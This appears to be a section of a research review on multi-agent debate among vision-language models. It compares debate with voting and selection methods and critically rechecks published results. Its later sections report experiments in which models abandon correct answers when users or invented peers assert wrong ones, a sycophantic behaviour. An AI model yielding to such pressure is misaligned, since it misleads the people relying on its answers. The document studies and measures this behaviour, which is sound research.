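Some uses of VLMs leave no time for a long debate. In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared debate with a faster way of using several models' descriptions of a street scene. They tested three small VLMs on 300 images from the driving dataset NuScenes. To provoke more hallucinations, they shrank the images and made the models' output more random.

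In the debate, each model wrote a caption and then revised it twice, with the image and the other models' latest captions in its prompt. The alternative selects a caption without revising any. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the vectors form the rows of a matrix *M*. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the matrix into

M = R + E,

where *R* keeps the few patterns that explain at least 95% of the variation and *E* contains the rest. The method picks the caption whose row in *E* is shortest, because that caption deviates least from what the captions have in common.

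The table gives the share of final captions without hallucinations, which GPT-4o judged with the help of the dataset's labels and people then checked.

| Method | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One caption | 71% | 80% | 71% | |
| Selection among one model's captions | 78% | 81% | 73% | |
| Caption after two revision rounds | 82% | 79% | 81% | |
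| Selection among all models' captions | | | | 87% |
| Time for debate (seconds) | 1.80 | 2.56 | 1.72 | |
| Time for selection (seconds) | | | | 0.84 |

Revision helped the two weaker models by 10 and 11 points. Long and colleagues report smaller gains, 8 points for Qwen and 4 for DeepSeek, because they measure from the selection results instead of the original captions. LLaVA, the best model at the start, lost one point, or about three captions. Long and colleagues suggest that it became too cautious and left out details, but that should reduce hallucinations. LLaVA may instead have copied false details from the weaker models.

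Selection scored 5 points higher than the best debate result and took about half the time or less. The timing test used one caption from each model, but another test of the method used ten per scene. The paper doesn't make clear how many captions the 87% result used, so the accuracy and the time may come from different set-ups.

The score also ignores omissions, which favours vague captions. In the paper's example, the caption closest to the consensus mentions parked cars, a person near the curb and light traffic, but gives no colours or exact positions. If only one model notices a pedestrian, the method may treat this correct and important detail as a hallucination.

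## M3MAD-Bench: debate and simpler methods under one protocol

The systems described so far used different models, prompts, questions and baselines, so their gains are hard to compare. Li and colleagues built M3MAD-Bench to run several kinds of debate and several simpler methods on the same questions. It has 13 datasets, seven with text only and six with images, and they sampled 500 questions from each. They tested nine models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and used five of them for the image questions. They graded the final answers with a separate model trained to check answers.

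The image datasets are MME (yes/no questions), MathVista and MathVision (mathematics with figures), PathVQA (tissue images), MME-Reasoning (logic) and VisualPuzzles. Each model answered them in six ways:

- **Direct answer.** The model answers once, with no instruction to reason.
- **Step by step.** The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain of thought.
- **Self-consistency.** The model writes five reasoned answers, and the most common one wins.
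- **Consensus debate.** Three copies of the model exchange solutions for two rounds, as in the method of Du and colleagues.
- **Adversarial debate.** Two debaters take opposite sides for three rounds, following *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*.
- **DMAD (diverse multi-agent debate).** Three copies of the model debate for three rounds, each with its own way of reasoning.

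Self-consistency uses five answers, while consensus debate uses at least six and DMAD at least nine. The comparison therefore slightly favours debate, but much less than a comparison with a single answer would.

### DMAD: one model, three ways of reasoning

In *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that copies of one model repeat the same mistakes because they all approach a question in the same way. They compare this to "mental set", the psychological term for sticking to a familiar method when the problem needs another. Their debate system, DMAD, therefore gives each copy a different method, which the copy keeps throughout the debate.

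For image questions, the first agent answers directly. The second writes a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image with their attributes and relations, and then answers with the graph in its prompt. The third breaks the question into simpler ones, answers those, and combines the results. On the dinner-table question, the second agent would list the cutlery at each place, and the third might first ask how many places there are and then whether each has a fork. After the first round, every agent receives the others' reasoning and answers. A vote or a judge picks the final answer.

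In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the answer depends on a 30% discount that the second agent left out of its scene graph. Only the third agent was right at first. In the next round, the second agent added the discount, and all three answered correctly. When all three agents answered directly, or all used scene graphs, they were still wrong after five rounds.

The table gives scores from the original experiments for two models that are now old. ScienceQA has multiple-choice questions, and MM-Vet has free-form ones.

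| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, ScienceQA | Gemini 1.5 Flash, MM-Vet | GPT-4o, MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answers, no debate | 84.2 | 64.5 | 72.0 |
| Scene graphs, no debate | 84.2 | 65.7 | 74.1 |
| Sub-questions, no debate | 86.6 | 65.5 | 73.3 |
| Debate, all direct | 84.8 | 70.3 | 77.5 |
| Debate, all scene graphs | 84.6 | 67.8 | 78.3 |
| Debate, all sub-questions | 86.7 | 66.7 | 77.8 |
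| DMAD | 85.6 | 71.4 | 79.3 |

On ScienceQA, the choice of reasoning method matters more than debate. Breaking the question into sub-questions, without debate, scores one point higher than DMAD. DMAD's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing beforehand which method suits a dataset.

The gains on MM-Vet are larger but harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues could not put free-form answers to a vote, so a judge chose the best of the three after each debate round. The methods without debate had no such selection, so part of the gain may come from the judge.

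DMAD also needs a fairly capable model. LLaVA-1.6-13B often produced nonsense once the debate filled its prompt, and Liu and colleagues left it out of the MM-Vet debates.

### Results on images

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over M3MAD-Bench's six image datasets.

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Self-consistency | Consensus debate | Adversarial debate | DMAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
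| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 19.0 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 37.9 | 44.4 |

DMAD scores highest for all five models. Consensus debate scores 2.1 to 5.2 points higher than self-consistency for all five, but lower than a direct answer for GPT-4o-mini.

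Two of the averages for InternVL3-14B do not match the scores behind them. The paper reports that the model's VisualPuzzles score rises from 40.2% with a direct answer to 54.2% with consensus debate, and cites this gain as evidence that debate helps with reasoning. The average in the consensus debate row implies a score of about 45.2%, so someone probably swapped two digits. The gain would then be 5 points instead of 14. The other mismatch is the step-by-step average, which should be 47.2 if the six individual scores are right.

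PathVQA affects the comparison much more. Step-by-step reasoning lowered every model's score on it, from 45.4% to 26.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 39.6% to 14.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Self-consistency scores fell too, because the method votes over reasoned answers. A likely cause of the drops is that PathVQA expects very short answers, and models that reason first tend to give longer or more hedged ones. Oddly, InternVL3-8B got 44.4% with one reasoned answer but only 32.0% with a vote over five, and voting alone shouldn't lower a score by 12 points.

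The next table leaves out PathVQA and uses 45.2% for the doubtful VisualPuzzles score.

| Model | Direct | Self-consistency | Consensus debate | DMAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 20.6 | 19.4 | 23.8 | 26.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.3 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 45.8 |

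For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, consensus debate's lead over self-consistency shrinks from 3.3 points (before rounding) to 0.9. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The standard error of an average over five datasets is about 0.9 points, so a lead of 0.9 points could easily be chance.

Debate leads self-consistency for all five models, though, which suggests a small real gain. The lead is largest for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, at 4.3 points, but most of that comes from MME, where self-consistency scored 29.2% and debate 45.0%. Guessing would score 50% on MME's yes/no questions, so debate may mainly have reduced the number of invalid answers. On the other four datasets, debate's lead with LLaVA averages 1.5 points.

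Most of DMAD's advantage over consensus debate also comes from PathVQA. Without that dataset, the two differ by less than a point for every model except LLaVA. One of DMAD's three agents always answers directly, which works better on PathVQA. This is a benefit of mixing methods, but weaker evidence that agents learn from one another's perspectives.

With GPT-4o-mini, consensus debate scored 10.2 points lower than direct answers on PathVQA but averaged 1.3 points higher on the other datasets.

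### Where debate helped and where it hurt

Li and colleagues conclude that debate helps more with reasoning than with knowledge, and the image results partly support this. Averaged over the five models, consensus debate beat direct answers by 4.2 points on MME-Reasoning, 3.7 on VisualPuzzles and 3.2 on MathVista, but by only 1.6 on MME and MathVision. Its lead over self-consistency was most consistent on MME-Reasoning, where it ranged from 2.4 to 4.2 points across the models.

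Adversarial debate did worse than consensus debate for every model, on both images and text. Li and colleagues blame the conflicting arguments it adds, while Nguyen and colleagues blame its rule for ending debates early.

The MME scores suggest a simpler reason. The negative debater has to reject the first answer and propose another, which on a yes/no question can only be the opposite. If the judge can't tell which argument is better, accuracy moves towards 50%. InternVL3-8B fell from 85.0% to 50.2%, while LLaVA rose from 40.2% to 50.8%. Adversarial debate also lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's MM-Vet score in Liu and colleagues' experiments, from 64.5 to between 42.7 and 54.6.

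On text, consensus debate beat self-consistency by an average of only 0.6 points across five models. DMAD scored below direct answers for all five, partly because its text version requires one agent to write a program, which suits few questions outside mathematics. Results conflict even on competition mathematics with GPT-4o-mini, where Liu and colleagues found DMAD slightly better than consensus debate (71.1% against 70.6%), while Li and colleagues found it 6 points worse (75.4% against 81.4%).

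Nguyen and colleagues reran the debates with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, averaging three runs. Their scores for direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and self-consistency exactly match Li and colleagues' scores, so Nguyen and colleagues probably copied them.

For InternVL3-8B, consensus debate now scored below a direct answer. Nearly all of the change again came from PathVQA, where its score fell from 52.0% to 37.4%. On the other five datasets it averaged 51.2%, slightly higher than before. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the lead over self-consistency on those five datasets was only 0.2 points.

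Debate beat self-consistency by 10.4 points with Gemma-3-4B, a far larger lead than with any other model. Gemma's scores for direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and self-consistency were within 0.3 points of one another, which may mean that it answered in much the same way under all three. Nguyen and colleagues also used the method from *Debate with Images*, which was designed to detect deception, to answer questions. It scored 3 to 7 points below direct answers for all three small models.

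### Rounds, agents, mixed models and cost

Extra rounds did not steadily improve consensus debate in M3MAD-Bench. Accuracy on MathVista rose and fell as rounds were added, and on a text dataset of competition mathematics it gradually fell after the first few rounds. Liu and colleagues had found that more rounds usually helped, but with Gemini, two rounds of debate using different reasoning methods helped more than extending an ordinary debate to five rounds.

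Li and colleagues recommend adding agents instead of rounds. With two, three, four, five and six copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on MathVista was 66.6, 67.8, 67.2, 66.4 and 70.2%. These results are weak support for the recommendation, because five agents did no better than two, and the rise at six is less than two standard errors. Self-consistency with five answers reached 67.0% on the same dataset. A fair comparison for the six-agent debate would be a vote over twelve or more answers, but the paper doesn't include one.

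M3MAD-Bench also tests debates among different models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using MME, MME-Reasoning and MathVista for the image questions. It concludes that mixing models seldom beats the best group of identical agents. But it picks the best model separately for each dataset, which nobody could do beforehand. Some of the summary averages also differ from the detailed scores. The table uses the detailed scores and compares each mixed group with the one model that did best over all three datasets.

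| Method | Mixed models | Best single model debating with itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus debate | 61.9 | 61.6 (InternVL3-8B) |
| Adversarial debate | 49.6 | 49.5 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| DMAD | 58.3 | 61.1 (InternVL3-8B) |

With consensus debate, the mixed group matched its best member, even though the pool of image models included LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which scores about 30% on these datasets when it debates with itself. This result is more favourable to mixing models than the paper's conclusion suggests, but less favourable than the gains in WISE.

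All three forms of debate used far more tokens and time than the simpler methods, and most of the extra tokens were input tokens. Li and colleagues consider the gains small relative to the added tokens and time.

### What went wrong in 100 failed debates

Li and colleagues examined 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by hand into four categories.

- **Collective delusion:** agents reinforce one another's false assumptions.
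- **Selection failure:** a right answer appears during the debate, but the aggregation rule passes over it.
- **Incorrect conformity:** an agent with a right answer gives it up for the group's wrong one.
- **Context degradation:** the debate gets worse over the rounds because agents repeat themselves or stop following the answer format.

Collective delusion accounted for 65% of the failures and selection failure for 17%. The other two categories made up the remaining 18%.

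Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 cases involved images. If they sampled evenly from all the failed debates in their main experiments, about 54 would have involved images, based on the accuracy figures. The shares could differ a lot between image and text cases, since copies of a VLM tend to misread an image in the same way.

The 65% figure also doesn't show that debate caused those failures. If all three agents start with the same wrong answer, a vote would fail too, and their agreement only looks like reinforcement. Sorting the failures of a plain vote over the same first answers would show how many wrong answers the debate added.

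Selection failures indicate how much a better aggregation rule could improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 52.4% of the image questions wrong in consensus debate. If a right answer appeared in 17% of those failed debates, a perfect rule would add about 9 points, more than debate gained over any baseline for that model.

A successful debate from the same paper shows that agents can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The question asks how many objects remain after removing all blue balls and all big yellow rubber balls. One agent counted eight objects, removed one blue ball and answered seven. Another counted seven and correctly answered six. The third also answered six, but it had removed a yellow ball that wasn't there. The first agent then recounted and changed its answer to six. A vote before the debate would also have returned six, partly because the third agent hallucinated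 the yellow ball.

### Why exchange alone may not help

Debate's lead over self-consistency is small enough to raise the question of whether we should expect debate to help at all. Choi and colleagues address this question with their model, in which an agent adds one to an answer's weight each time another agent gives that answer.

Let *A* be the sum of an agent's weights and *p* the share on the right answer, which is also the agent's probability of giving that answer. The agent observes *n* answers, and each comes from an agent with its own probability of being right. If those probabilities average *q*, the expected new share is

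E[p′] = (A·p + n·q) / (A + n).

When *q* equals *p*, this reduces to *p*. A sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so *p* is 0.6, and it observes five answers from agents like itself. On average three are right, which changes the weights to 6 and 4 and leaves *p* at 0.6. If all five are right, *p* rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4.

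The result concerns each agent's accuracy, not the accuracy of the final vote. Debate can remove the benefit of voting even when it doesn't lower any agent's average accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate makes them all agree but leaves their individual accuracy at 60%, the vote is also right only 60% of the time.

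Choi and colleagues also prove that voting becomes more reliable with more agents, provided the right answer is the most likely one. Their main bound applies only to groups of more than K/Δ² agents, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability. With two options and a lead of 0.2, that is more than 50 agents, so they give a separate result for small groups.

The martingale result has two main conditions. The first is that the agents observed are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent observing them. An agent that observes stronger agents is expected to improve, and one that observes weaker agents is expected to get worse. Choi and colleagues extend the proof to groups of mixed strength and find that a measure of the group's collective belief still does not change on average.

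The second condition is that agents count answers without judging them. If an agent gives a right answer more weight than a wrong one, accuracy should rise. In the example above, with three right and two wrong answers, adding 1.5 instead of 1 for each right answer would make the weights 7.5 and 4, raising the right answer's share from 0.60 to 0.65. If wrong answers were more persuasive, perhaps because they included invented details, that share would fall. New evidence, such as a tool's output or a closer crop of the image, could also break the condition.

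On text questions, Choi and colleagues found that agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts. But the model doesn't explain their result on simple arithmetic with Qwen2.5-7B. A single agent scored 81.4% and a vote over five first answers scored 99.0%. Three rounds of debate reduced accuracy to 67.0%, below that of a single agent.

One of Liu and colleagues' ablations suggests that agents often do little more than count answers. When the agents exchanged answers without the reasoning behind them, DMAD's accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 1.7 points for LLaVA-1.6-13B, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 0.1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o's drop amounts to one question, because it answered only 100.

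Choi and colleagues then tried to make debate favour right answers. In one version, an agent that gave a right answer at any point kept it for good. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to between 82 and 84%, compared with 76.9% for a plain vote, but it requires the answer key. They also tested two practical versions. In one, agents kept an answer if it matched the previous majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but their best average was 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

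*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tries to meet the same condition in a different way. It has agents state their confidence, which helps if confident answers are more often right, and starts the debate from a more varied set of answers. With these changes, debate did better than both ordinary debate and voting on six text benchmarks.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a model on pairs of conflicting solutions, prompting it to find exactly where they conflict, explain which steps are wrong, and switch to the other solution only if it is right. An agent that has learned to do this no longer chooses an answer only by counting how many agents gave it.

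Whether the neutral result applies to a model may depend on how well the model judges answers. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over a vote, while copies of the newer Qwen3-4B improved from round to round. Even then, the debate sometimes failed to select a right answer that an agent had proposed, as also happened in M3MAD-Bench.

### Frontier models on physics problems

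The image models in M3MAD-Bench are small or old, and stronger ones might be better at judging one another's answers. Kwak, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, combined models that were among the strongest in mid-2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their system won a competition on college-level physics problems.

SeePhys Pro presents the same 200 problems at four levels, from text only (level 1) to a single image containing both the text and the figure (level 4). A fifth level has 30 problems with photographs. The three models first answer independently. If at least two agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise Gemini checks every solution against the problem and removes those it doesn't consider fully correct. The models then solve the problem again with the remaining solutions in their prompts, for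 at most two more rounds, but they never criticise one another directly.

On the text-only level, Kwak and colleagues separated the effect of combining answers from that of formatting them.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72.0 |
| Majority of three models, original format | 74.5 |
| The same answers in the expected format | 79.5 |
| Full system | 80.5 |

The majority vote added 2.5 points, or five problems, and rewriting its answers with standard units and notation added another 5. Nearly identical submissions to the competition could differ in score by one to three problems. GPT-5.5 on its own apparently did not get the same reformatting, so its disadvantage may be smaller than it appears in the table.

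Further debate rounds added no net correct answers. Many were unnecessary because about 58 of 63 apparent three-way disagreements were equivalent answers written differently. Using the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 to settle disagreements didn't help either. Kwak and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from choosing reliably among the first answers.

When the problem was entirely in an image, how the system read the image mattered most. Accuracy on level 4 was 54.0% with the original image and 77.5% when another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, separated the text from the figure, transcribed the text, and described the figure in both words and drawing code. Kwak and colleagues report 54.0% both for GPT-5.5 alone and for the debating group with the original image, so either debate did not change accuracy at this level or they used one result for both.

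In one problem, a coil rotates in a magnetic field that covers only half of its path, a detail shown only in the figure. Claude missed this and calculated a peak voltage of 40 V instead of 20 V. When the prompts included a written description of the figure, all three models answered correctly in the first round, so they had no disagreement to debate.

Overall, the system scored 80.2% on the public problems, where GPT-5.5 alone scored 64.3%. The system's score fell to 74.3% on the larger hidden test. Kwak and colleagues had used the public leaderboard to choose between versions, which may explain part of the drop.

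On the photographs, Gemini alone solved 28 of 30 problems (93.3%), while the three models combined scored about 50%. When the answer options appeared inside the picture, GPT-5.5 and Claude gave the calculated value, but Gemini gave the option letter that the scoring required. The other two outvoted Gemini, and Kwak and colleagues used Gemini alone for this level.

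## Correct answers given up under peer pressure

An agent in a debate may replace its right answer with another agent's wrong one even though nothing in the image supports the change. Researchers use "sycophancy" for yielding to what another party, usually a user, asserts, and "conformity" for yielding to a group. The study of conformity goes back to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people did a simple visual task after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants followed the group in about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the experiment by replacing the participant with a language model and the visual task with written questions.

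A revision round can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer or fix a wrong one. The agent's prompt contains other agents' answers and a request for an updated answer, which may suggest that a change is expected. If the other agents agree on a different answer, the agent also faces a majority. But an agent that never changes its answer can't benefit from a correct objection, so experiments need to measure both kinds of change.

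### A wrong answer from the user

The most detailed experiment on images uses pressure from a user. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLMs that reason before they answer. The 462 questions came from PathVQA (yes/no questions only), MathVision, ClockQA (reading analogue clocks) and SB-Bench (photographs of people, with questions that test for stereotypes). The researchers kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly without pressure, which left 214 to 308 per model.

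They then asserted a wrong answer, X, in five wordings. In the one-turn version, the assertion follows the question in the same message. In the two-turn version, which is closer to a revision round, the model answers first and the assertion comes in the next message. The table gives the share of right answers that changed to the suggested wrong one, averaged over the five models.

| Wording | One turn (%) | Two turns (%) |
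| --- | --- | --- |
| "The answer is X." | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| The user claims to be an expert | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| Everyone the user has consulted agrees | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| The user believes it is X | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| The user is absolutely convinced it is X | 24.0 | 23.8 |

The bare statement "The answer is X" had the strongest effect, and this held for most of the paraphrases that Islam and colleagues tried. One possible reason is that a model treats the bare statement as information supplied with the question, whereas "I am convinced" marks the answer as an opinion.

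The next table gives the same measure for each model, over all questions and for PathVQA alone.

| Model | All, one turn | All, two turns | PathVQA, one turn | PathVQA, two turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 | 60.7 | 85.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 | 72.1 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0 | 23.6 | 25.7 | 59.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 | 80.3 | 85.8 |
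| Grok 4.2 | 36.9 | 10.8 | 74.3 | 26.5 |

The PathVQA figures are probably less alarming than they look, because many of Claude's correct answers there were likely guesses. Claude answered about 94 of the 150 yes/no questions correctly and 56 wrongly. If the errors came from guessing, it would have guessed right about as often as wrong, so about 56 of the 94 correct answers could have been luck. There is little reason for a model to keep a guess when the user gives a different answer.

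### When the description of the image changes

Islam and colleagues also checked whether the pressure changed the models' reasoning. Three language models acted as judges, the third only to break ties. The judges labelled separately whether the final answer had changed to the user's and whether the reasoning had shifted towards it. If the reasoning had shifted, they also marked where the shift began.

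On ClockQA, the change from a correct answer began in the description of the image in 86 to 100% of cases, with the model reporting a different clock reading from the one it had given without pressure. On SB-Bench, the change mostly began when the model accepted the user's view as a reason to reconsider. Where the change began is uncertain, because human annotators often disagreed about it with the judges and with one another. ClockQA also provides few cases, since no model had read more than 17 of the 62 clocks correctly.

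When a model changes its description of an image after seeing a suggested answer, the language model probably wrote the new description to fit that answer. In the usual VLM design, the encoder processes the image without the text, so the suggested answer can't change the visual information it produces. In a debate, other agents would then receive the new description as evidence, which is how visual errors can grow along a chain of agents.

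The reasoning and the answer nearly always changed together. To test whether the reasoning drives the answer, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had yielded to all five wordings of the user's assertion. They replaced the model's reasoning with its earlier, correct reasoning, left the assertion in place, and had the model write only the final answer. This restored 79.2% of the answers on MathVision but only 31.4% on PathVQA. The MathVision result is less surprising if the restored reasoning already stated the answer, since the model then only had to repeat it.

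### From users to other agents

Models may defer to users more than to other models, so these rates don't apply directly to debate. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared the two sources of pressure on 400 text-only questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer. The model changed 44% of its answers when the user asserted a wrong one, and 75.75% when three named models argued for the wrong answer and a final line stated that all three agreed. With the same arguments but without the names and final line, it changed only 35.75%, so a statement of agreement can matter more than the arguments.

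Training to please users doesn't fully explain yielding to peers. Models without instruction training yielded at least as often as the finished versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. Newer language models also yield. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) asked frontier models the same question many times and found that an invented consensus shifted the distribution of their answers.

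Few experiments test peer pressure among VLMs directly. The clearest, *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif et al., 2026), asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one open-ended question about each of 2,000 computer-generated images. Each model then answered again after receiving real answers from other models, matching answers from three invented peers, or no peer answers. The paper subtracted the changes that occurred without peer answers from those that occurred with them.

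Real peer answers did more good than harm by this measure. With them, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose by 8.7 to 34.9 percentage points. Five of the ten models showed no clear increase in the share of right answers they gave up, and only one showed an increase of more than ten points. All ten models gave up more right answers with the invented unanimous peers than with the real ones.

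This is encouraging for debates among different VLMs, whose answers vary more than those of invented peers. But the experiment covers only one exchange, and copies of one VLM often agree on the same wrong answer. A low rate of yielding also isn't enough. When a user asserted a wrong answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest right answers of the ten models, but it also corrected the fewest wrong ones under the same challenges.

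### Text-only debates that lose accuracy

Wynn and colleagues studied real debates among text models. Groups of three models answered 100 questions from each dataset and revised their answers twice. The researchers repeated this with five random samples. The table compares a vote over the first answers with a vote after the debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
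| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama-3.1-8B, one Mistral-7B | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including some in which the stronger models were in the majority. The clearest example is the group with two Llamas and one Mistral. The losses with two copies of GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be due to chance.

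Accuracy often kept falling from round to round, and agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They gave up right answers most often when no other agent agreed with them. A prompt that promised a reward for correct answers didn't reduce these harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

Debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups on CommonsenseQA but for only four on the GSM8K maths problems. Agents can check a calculation more easily than an answer to a commonsense question.

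Bertalanič and Fortuna ran ten copies of one model for three rounds under each of three conditions. The copies debated in the first and revised their answers alone in the second. In the third, each copy received other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without giving relevant evidence. A vote over the ten answers decided the result in every condition. GSM-Hard contains word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

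| Dataset and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

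Revising alone scored higher than debate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, even unrelated reasoning worked better than relevant reasoning from peers.

On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's debates corrected wrong answers at a rate of 18.9% and turned right answers wrong at a rate of 12.9%. Debate also made the agents agree more, with 90.1% giving the most common answer, compared with 81.7% when they revised alone. At least one agent had the right answer in 74.3% of cases, but the vote selected it in only 60.7%.

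Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers on GSM-Hard, but this may be due to the dataset's 350-token limit on replies rather than peer pressure. If the published token counts cover one round, as their size suggests, Ministral's replies in debate averaged 338 tokens, so many may have been cut off before they gave the answer. On MMLU-Hard, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral abandoned only 14.8% of its correct answers.

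### How much of the change needs a peer

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated the effect of a peer from the effect of the text itself. Six language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered text-only questions, received six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. Only the source of the lines varied between conditions.

| Added before the second answer | Right answers changed to wrong (%) |
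| --- | --- |
| Request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| "The answer is X", no speaker | 66.5 |
| The same, from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4 |
| Named people in a conversational tone | 66.8 |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

Most of the change therefore occurs without a peer. Labelling the lines as coming from numbered people reduced the change, while attributing them to an expert panel increased it by 12.9 points. The models seem to treat the repeated answer as evidence, which would also explain why the user's bare statement worked so well in *Talked Out of the Truth*. In a smaller test, describing the source as an "unrelated random string" reduced the changes from 97.0% for the bare lines to 52.0%.

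In a debate, repeating an answer can influence an agent in the way independent support would. When ten copies of a VLM debate, one that reads the image correctly may receive the same wrong answer from up to nine others that share a misreading.

The models were also confident in their new wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 0.92. A rule like DREAM's, which restores an earlier answer when the agent has become less certain, would therefore miss many of these changes. These were small models that chose an option without reasoning first, so the rates may be lower in debates where agents write out their reasoning.

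### Resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested whether prompts can reduce harmful yielding without reducing useful yielding. They used 23 open-weight language models, text-only questions and invented peers who all gave the same answer. Their two measures are:

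- **Resistance:** the share of right answers that a model keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer.
- **Receptivity:** the share of wrong answers that a model replaces with the right one when all its peers give it.

Resistance corresponds to 1 − NCR when the peers are wrong, and Receptivity to PCR when they are right. Without any remedy, Resistance was 74.9% and Receptivity 59.6% on MMLU. On SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts, Resistance was 17.8% and Receptivity 94.3%. Models yielded most on questions whose answers they could not check.

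The table gives the change in percentage points from four of the six methods. GPQA consists of hard science questions.

| Method | MMLU Resistance | MMLU Receptivity | GPQA Resistance | GPQA Receptivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devil's Advocate (adds a dissenter with another wrong answer) | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Change only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
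| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

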